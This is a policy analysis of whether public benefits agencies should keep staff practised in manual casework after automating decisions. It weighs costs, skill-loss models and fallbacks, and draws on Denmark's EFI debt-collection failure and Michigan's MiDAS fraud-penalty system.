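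Quick praise for an exercise deserves suspicion. In September 2023 Germany held a two-day exercise with all 16 states, in which a fictional cyberattack disabled public administration. The day after it ended, Bavaria's interior minister said it had shown the state's authorities to be well prepared, according to the Bavarian government's *Herrmann* (2023). DKKV, a German disaster-preparedness association, wrote that the critical analysis of the exercise was still to come. Estonia's government gave a more useful assessment after a crisis and evacuation exercise that year. In the Estonian government's *Government presented with overview of conclusions drawn from CREVEX23 exercise* (2023), the state secretary said that participants had mostly met the objectives and that every ministry would have to review its working procedures.

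An auditor who has only a morning could skip the files, visit an office unannounced, pick three people from the fallback list, and watch each one find the forms and decide a claim.

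## Working out whether it is worth the cost

Claims processed by hand, drills and tests all take staff time that a busy agency could use elsewhere. The agency gives up this time every year, but gets most of the benefit only in a year when it loses its automated system.

### The price of a 2% share

For the agency with a million applications a year, a 2% share takes the work of about 27 full-time staff. If each costs $100,000 a year including overheads, the agency spends about $2.7 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an interruption each year, or one every 20 years on average. The agency then spends about $53 million on practice for each interruption, so the practice has to prevent at least that much harm each time. In general:

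> harm to prevent per interruption = (yearly cost − yearly value of errors found) ÷ yearly chance of an interruption

Staff who decide cases by hand may find faults in the automated system, so the formula subtracts the value of finding them. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost | Harm to prevent per interruption |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $2.7 million | $53 million |
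| 1% share | $1.3 million | $27 million |
| $75,000 per worker | $2.0 million | $40 million |
| Four hours per case | $5.3 million | $107 million |
| Errors found are worth $1 million a year | $2.7 million | $33 million |
| 1% yearly chance of an interruption | $2.7 million | $267 million |
| 10% yearly chance | $2.7 million | $27 million |
| 2.3% share, a third of it disputed claims, with a second official for disagreements | $5.6 million | $112 million |

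The cost per worker is fairly easy to check. Gældsstyrelsen's *Årsberetning 2018*, the annual report of Denmark's debt-collection agency, gives a budget of DKK 756 million for 2019, when the agency planned to reach 1,500 full-time staff. That is about DKK 500,000 per planned employee, or about $75,000 at the time. The hours per case are less certain. If a manual case took about 9.5 hours, as long as a food-assistance quality-control review, the harm that manual processing must prevent to justify its cost would rise to $253 million.

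The yearly chance of an interruption is the hardest figure to estimate, and the agency's record isn't enough to estimate it. A system that has run for ten years without an interruption could still have a yearly chance as high as 26%, which would give it a 5% chance of ten such years in a row. It is more useful to list the possible causes, such as a cyberattack, a dispute with the supplier or a court ruling, and estimate the chance of each. The agency should leave out events in which practiced staff could do little. Adjudicators can't decide many claims if a cyberattack also disables the wage records and the payment system, but they would have everything they need after a court ruling against the software.

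The value of the errors that manual processing finds is easy to exaggerate. In August 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 fraud penalties, many of them produced by its computer system, MiDAS. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), the agency reversed about 44,000 and refunded $20.8 million. A manual check of 50 random fraud decisions would probably have found about 35 wrong, and could have stopped the program within weeks without anyone processing thousands of cases by hand. Even a fault that affects one application in a thousand has a 91% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 2,400. An agency that already has a good quality-control sample should therefore count only the additional errors found by the manual share as a benefit.

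### How much harm practice could prevent

If an interruption lasted six months and nobody else at the agency could decide claims, the 200 people who stay in practice under a 2% share could decide 75,000 claims. The share would break even if each decision prevented about $710 of harm. That much harm is plausible for a benefit that pays for food or rent, because a claimant who waits for months may fall into debt or lose a home. If the interruption lasted one month, each decision would have to prevent about $4,300 of harm, which is much less likely.

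For some years after automating, though, many of the agency's other staff will be former adjudicators who can decide claims. Suppose it has 200 experienced staff and keeps only some of them in practice. As in the earlier example, each practiced adjudicator can supervise two returning colleagues for a week, and those colleagues can then work alone. Nobody decides claims while teaching or being supervised, and each application delayed as a result costs the applicant $1,000. The last column gives the yearly chance of an interruption at which moving down from the row above becomes worthwhile.

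| People kept in practice | Manual share | Yearly cost | Weeks until all 200 are working | Applications delayed | Chance needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1% | $130,000 | 10 | 15,800 | |
| 20 | 0.2% | $270,000 | 5 | 8,500 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | $670,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | $1.3 million | 1 | 2,200 | 37% |
| 200 | 2% | $2.7 million | 0 | 0 | 62% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few people, because they can teach the others. With a 5% chance of an interruption, this agency should keep between 20 and 50 people in practice, which would cost at most a quarter as much as the 2% share. If colleagues needed four weeks of supervision instead of one, the delays would be four times as long and the chances in the last column would fall to a quarter of the values shown. The agency should then keep at least 50 people in practice, but still fewer than 100.

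The calculation no longer applies once the former adjudicators have left. Recruits may need a year to learn the job, so in a six-month interruption the agency would have only the staff who already process cases by hand. It could therefore start with a small share of cases, increase that share as experienced staff retire, and have the staff who work by hand train the replacements.

### Why an agency may let practice lapse

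Even if practice is worth its cost, careful managers may cut it as the automated system improves. Gan and Gan simulate an organization that pays for training and practice, bears all the harm from missed errors, and tries to minimize the total cost. They test it with automated checkers of different quality.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught at the start of an interruption | Caught ten periods later |
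|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When an interruption begins after a long period of normal service, staff who have worked with the best checker catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the relevant training would catch. The organization starts retraining at once and nearly closes the gap within ten periods, but that is too late for people whose cases it decided in the first few periods.

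These results come from a model and don't show that the organization made a mistake. Averaged over normal service and interruptions, the organization misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. A manager who cares about the average would choose the best checker and accept more missed errors during interruptions. A legislator might still object, because applicants don't choose whether to apply during an interruption.

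The legislator could require the organization to be able to catch at least 50% of errors whenever an interruption begins. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds nothing to the cost, because the organization already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15%, which is only a fifth of what the organization saved by moving from the intermediate checker to the best one. However, the checker in this illustration is out of service a fifth of the time. An organization that expected interruptions to be much rarer would probably choose to keep less skill, and the requirement might then add a larger percentage to its costs. The legislator can set the requirement without knowing how likely an interruption is, whereas the break-even calculation depends on that likelihood.

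A real agency has even less incentive to keep up practice because claimants bear much of the harm from its mistakes. In the illustration, an organization that uses the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm maintains so little skill that it catches 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, instead of 50%.

Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about employers, and separate two kinds of improvement in AI. When workers can't change jobs, a more capable system doesn't change how much the employer invests in their fallback skill, because that skill matters only when the system fails. A more reliable system reduces the investment, because it fails less often. At the same time, workers have to be involved in more of the work to keep their skill steady. The share they need is

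> γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. With the values the paper uses in an illustration, 0.5 for φ and 0.3 for γ, workers need to be involved in 57% of the work when the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails 5% of the time, they need to be involved in 92%. Like Bauer's percentages, these don't apply to staff who regularly decide whole cases themselves.

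In the model's last period, the employer stops investing in any worker who is less capable than the AI, because it has no later periods in which to benefit from the worker's skill. A program director who expects to leave in two years has much the same incentive. If workers can change jobs but care little about what a job teaches them, the employer invests less than it would if they had to stay, because some of them will take their skill elsewhere. If they care a lot about learning, the employer may invest more to attract them. A benefits agency could test which case applies by asking departing adjudicators whether they left because the work had become dull.

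### Whether dependence can become irreversible

The calculations so far assume that an agency can eventually rebuild its skill. Practice would be worth much more if the loss were permanent. Park and colleagues argue that the loss is nearly permanent, but their own equations imply that skill does recover, though slowly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials also use their own judgment when applying the law and can refuse orders. If AI supplied the revenue, security and administration, a government would have less reason to respond to its citizens, even if it still held elections. Governments that limited their use of AI would fear falling behind those that did not. The paper concludes that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible"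 loss of influence over the institutions that govern them.

A manual share would do little to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence because the government no longer needs them, whether or not officials remember how to do their jobs. An agency whose adjudicators decide 2% of claims could easily manage without them, so their refusal to follow an order would have little effect. The share might help in a smaller way. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated administration to become too complex for people to review without more AI, and officials who still decide cases could at least explain to a court or legislator what a lawful decision involves.

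The paper also suggests that people may stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which could leave an agency short of recruits well before it has automated everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Frequent or long interruptions would give governments a reason to keep trained staff.

A more modest argument for keeping casework skill is that it leaves the agency free to change its mind. Suppose the agency expects to know in five years whether it wants to go on using the automated system. Keeping the 2% share until then would cost about $13 million. If it let the skill go and then decided to return to manual work, it would have to train 200 recruits for a year, at a cost of about $20 million. If it could use the system during that year, it would have no other losses. In that case, the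 share would be worth keeping only if the chance of returning to manual work were at least two in three.

If the agency had to stop using the system immediately, about 150,000 applications that practiced staff could have decided would also wait while the recruits trained. At $1,000 per delayed application, this would bring the total loss to $170 million, and an 8% chance of it happening would justify the cost of the hand-processed share. An agency that mainly wants to keep the option of stopping could spend much less. Ten people each deciding 100 cases a year by hand would cost under $700,000 over the five years, and they could teach the recruits.

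### Denmark's return to manual debt collection

Two governments have had to give automated work back to staff, and their experience shows some of what makes this difficult. In September 2013 the Danish tax administration, SKAT, began using a system called EFI to collect debts to public bodies, from unpaid taxes to parking fees. The national auditor, Rigsrevisionen, found in its *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) that SKAT had known before the launch that the old data contained errors, including wrong limitation periods, which determine when a debt expires. SKAT had also not worked out how many staff it would need to do by hand what EFI could not yet do. A year after the launch, it assigned 80% of its collection resources to fixing problems, which left 20% for collecting debts.

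The government closed EFI in autumn 2015 after finding serious errors, including illegal collection. Lauritzen and Monefeldt (2015), in *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131*, told parliament that a temporary unit would collect debts largely by hand. The tax ministry would meanwhile develop simpler legislation and a new system, which it hoped to have by about 2019.

Lost skill does not seem to have been the main obstacle. EFI had run for only two years, and by 2018 the debt agency was collecting about DKK 600 million a month, compared with 450 to 500 million before EFI closed. These figures overstate the improvement, because SKAT had diverted many staff to repairs in EFI's last years and the agency later concentrated on business debts that it could collect quickly. But they show that staff could still collect money without EFI.

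The agency was short of staff. Lauritzen and Dirks (2017), in *SAU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 315*, report that full-time collection staff fell from 1,111 in 2011 to 886 in 2015, then rose to 1,050 in early 2017, although reorganizations make the figures only roughly comparable. In 2018 the agency recruited nearly 700 people, and training them took up a large part of its resources. That year it also aimed to finish three-quarters of its review of cases in which EFI might have collected money unlawfully, but it finished only 27% because it had underestimated how complex the cases were and some of the groundwork had not been done. A group of practiced staff would probably have helped by handling difficult cases and teaching the recruits.

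The data and the law caused longer delays. *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015), the Danish tax ministry's report on EFI, could not establish whether 7.5 million of 20.5 million claims were still legally enforceable. Three years later, about 2.2 million debts still needed a manual legal check. Staff checked about 672,000 claims in 2020, well above their target of 400,000, according to a document published by the Danish parliament. They could evidently do the work, but there was a huge amount of it.

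The replacement system was also late. Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019) found that the last planned version could not support every kind of collection. Technical problems and poor data also delayed the ministry in connecting about 800 public bodies to the system. According to another Folketinget document, Denmark collected a record DKK 11.5 billion in 2021, but only about a third of it through the new system.

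The cleanup is still unfinished after 11 years. This summer the government decided to write off 6.3 million small faulty debts worth DKK 775 million, which leaves about 2.4 million that it can't yet collect (B.T.'s *Staten dropper at indkræve små gældsposter for 775 millioner* (2026)). In 2027 officials will manually review larger debts that people paid without knowing whether they were valid (B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig usikkerhed om gæld* (2026)). Total debts to public bodies grew from about DKK 118 billion at the end of 2018 to DKK 164 billion this autumn. But the number of people in debt has fallen from over 1.1 million to 687,000 since 2023 (B.T.'s *Knap en halv million færre har gæld til det offentlige* (2026)).

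Practice at manual casework cannot make up for information missing from a record, such as a date. An agency that wants to be able to return to manual work therefore also needs to keep complete records that staff can read without the automated system, including the legal basis for each decision.

### Michigan's fraud decisions

Michigan adopted MiDAS under financial pressure. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had criticized it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties, according to a University of Michigan explainer (Ford School, 2024). From October 2013, MiDAS identified fraud and imposed penalties, often without staff involvement.

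The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By May 2017 only trained staff made them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated decisions in 2016 and was working through about 28,000 in which staff had taken some part. If the 62,000 penalties in the final count include those 28,000, staff had taken part in at least 10,000 of the decisions the agency reversed, and their involvement had not been enough to prevent the errors.

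The review took two years, but these figures only count cases, so they don't show whether staff had lost skill or were too few. MiDAS had made fraud decisions for less than two years, so most experienced investigators would have had little time to forget the work. The state also did not return entirely to manual processing. Between January 2020 and December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed nearly all of them after manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. It recorded another 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 73% of them, partly with rules in MiDAS.

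The two cases don't support the claim that dependence is irreversible, but they are a weak test of it because both governments withdrew automated decisions after about two years, when people who remembered the old way of working were probably still available. An agency that discovered a similar fault after 20 years might have none of these people left. The cases also suggest that a new system may be riskiest in its first few years, when former adjudicators are easiest to bring back and processing a large share of cases by hand helps least.

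### Cheaper ways to prepare

An agency could prepare for an interruption by maintaining a second automated system instead of keeping hundreds of people in practice. The second system could take over the whole caseload, whereas the staff who process a 2% share by hand could handle 15% of it. But Denmark set aside DKK 1.1 billion (roughly $165 million) to replace its EFI system, including several years of operation and development. That would fund the 2% share for roughly 60 years. A benefits agency with one program would need a much smaller system, and it should be cheaper to write now that AI generates about three-quarters of Google's new code, as Singh and colleagues note. A second system is most useful if the first supplier fails or withdraws. It is less useful if both systems rely on the same faulty data or the same misreading of the law. EFI's data, for example, would have caused trouble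 in any system.

Simpler emergency rules might be the best value. If staff could decide a claim in 30 minutes by checking only identity, income and household size, 200 people could handle 60% of incoming claims instead of 15%. The legislature would have to approve these rules in advance, because an agency can't suspend parts of the law on its own. A simple rule could also have helped in Denmark, where 6.6 million of the 7.5 million doubtful claims in 2015 had an estimated value of DKK 2,000 or less. Together they made up only 15% of the doubtful claims' estimated value. The government could have cleared most of the backlog early by writing off these small claims, though this would have lost some revenue and been somewhat unfair.

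Another option is to pay first and check later. In a three-month interruption, the hypothetical agency would receive 250,000 applications. If it paid each applicant $1,000 before checking, 10% turned out to be ineligible, and it recovered none of the money from them, it would lose $25 million. With a 5% yearly chance of an interruption, that averages $1.25 million a year, less than half the cost of the 2% share. Staff would still have to do the checks eventually, and trying to recover the money could leave people with unexpected debts. This approach also doesn't suit every program. For example, officials need to inspect a building before people move in, in case it is unsafe.

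Recently retired adjudicators could return without long training. Paying 100 of them $2,000 each to spend a week every year on closed cases and changes in the law would cost the agency $200,000 a year. Borrowing staff from another state is less dependable, because that state has different rules and may lose its own system in the same cyberattack. Each state would also be tempted to rely on the others, and if all of them did, soon none would have skilled staff to lend. In some versions of Singh and colleagues' model, one of two identical employers invests in skill and the other draws on the workers it has trained.

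An agency that waits until an interruption begins to retrain people spends nothing on retraining beforehand. This works best when the interruption is long, since Gan and Gan's organization takes up to ten periods to recover most of its ability. But someone has to teach the people being retrained, and Denmark's nearly 700 recruits took up a great deal of their colleagues' time. In the meantime, the agency can catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, Gan and Gan's organization with the best checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption, enough to meet the 50% guarantee with no extra skill.

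These measures work better with a small practiced group, because somebody has to write sensible emergency rules, refresh the retired staff's skills, recognize when a second system is wrong, and check the provisional payments. An agency could afford 20 people for this at about $270,000 a year.

### Objections

Rapid improvement in AI may mean that an agency never needs its fallback for technical failures. If a supplier withdrew its model, the agency could perhaps have another company's model working with the same rules within weeks, and would hardly need its adjudicators. But a more capable model doesn't help if a court requires a human decision, or if nobody at the agency can tell whether the replacement is applying the law correctly. The pace of improvement is a good reason to keep fewer people in practice and to review the number every year, but it doesn't justify having nobody, since the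 first ten or 20 people cost so little.

A second objection is that hand-worked cases may be slower and less accurate. If staff wrongly decide an extra 5% of the 20,000 manual cases, 1,000 people a year are harmed to prepare for an interruption that may not come. At $1,000 of harm each, the manual share's total cost rises to $3.7 million a year, and the harm it has to prevent rises from $53 million to $73 million. The agency can avoid much of this by comparing each manual decision with the system's before it issues the notice, and by having staff practice on closed files where they are still weak. If the extra errors continue despite these checks, the agency should move more of the practice to closed files. It should also worry about how many claims those staff would get wrong when working full time during an interruption.

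A small group can't decide most of the applications under the normal rules. Twenty people could decide only 1.5% of them, and even the 200 would leave 85% undecided. If the agency has no former staff to bring back, no emergency rules and no power to pay provisionally, a manual share will leave most applicants waiting however well it works. A legislator who is asked to fund a manual share should therefore ask to see the emergency rules first.
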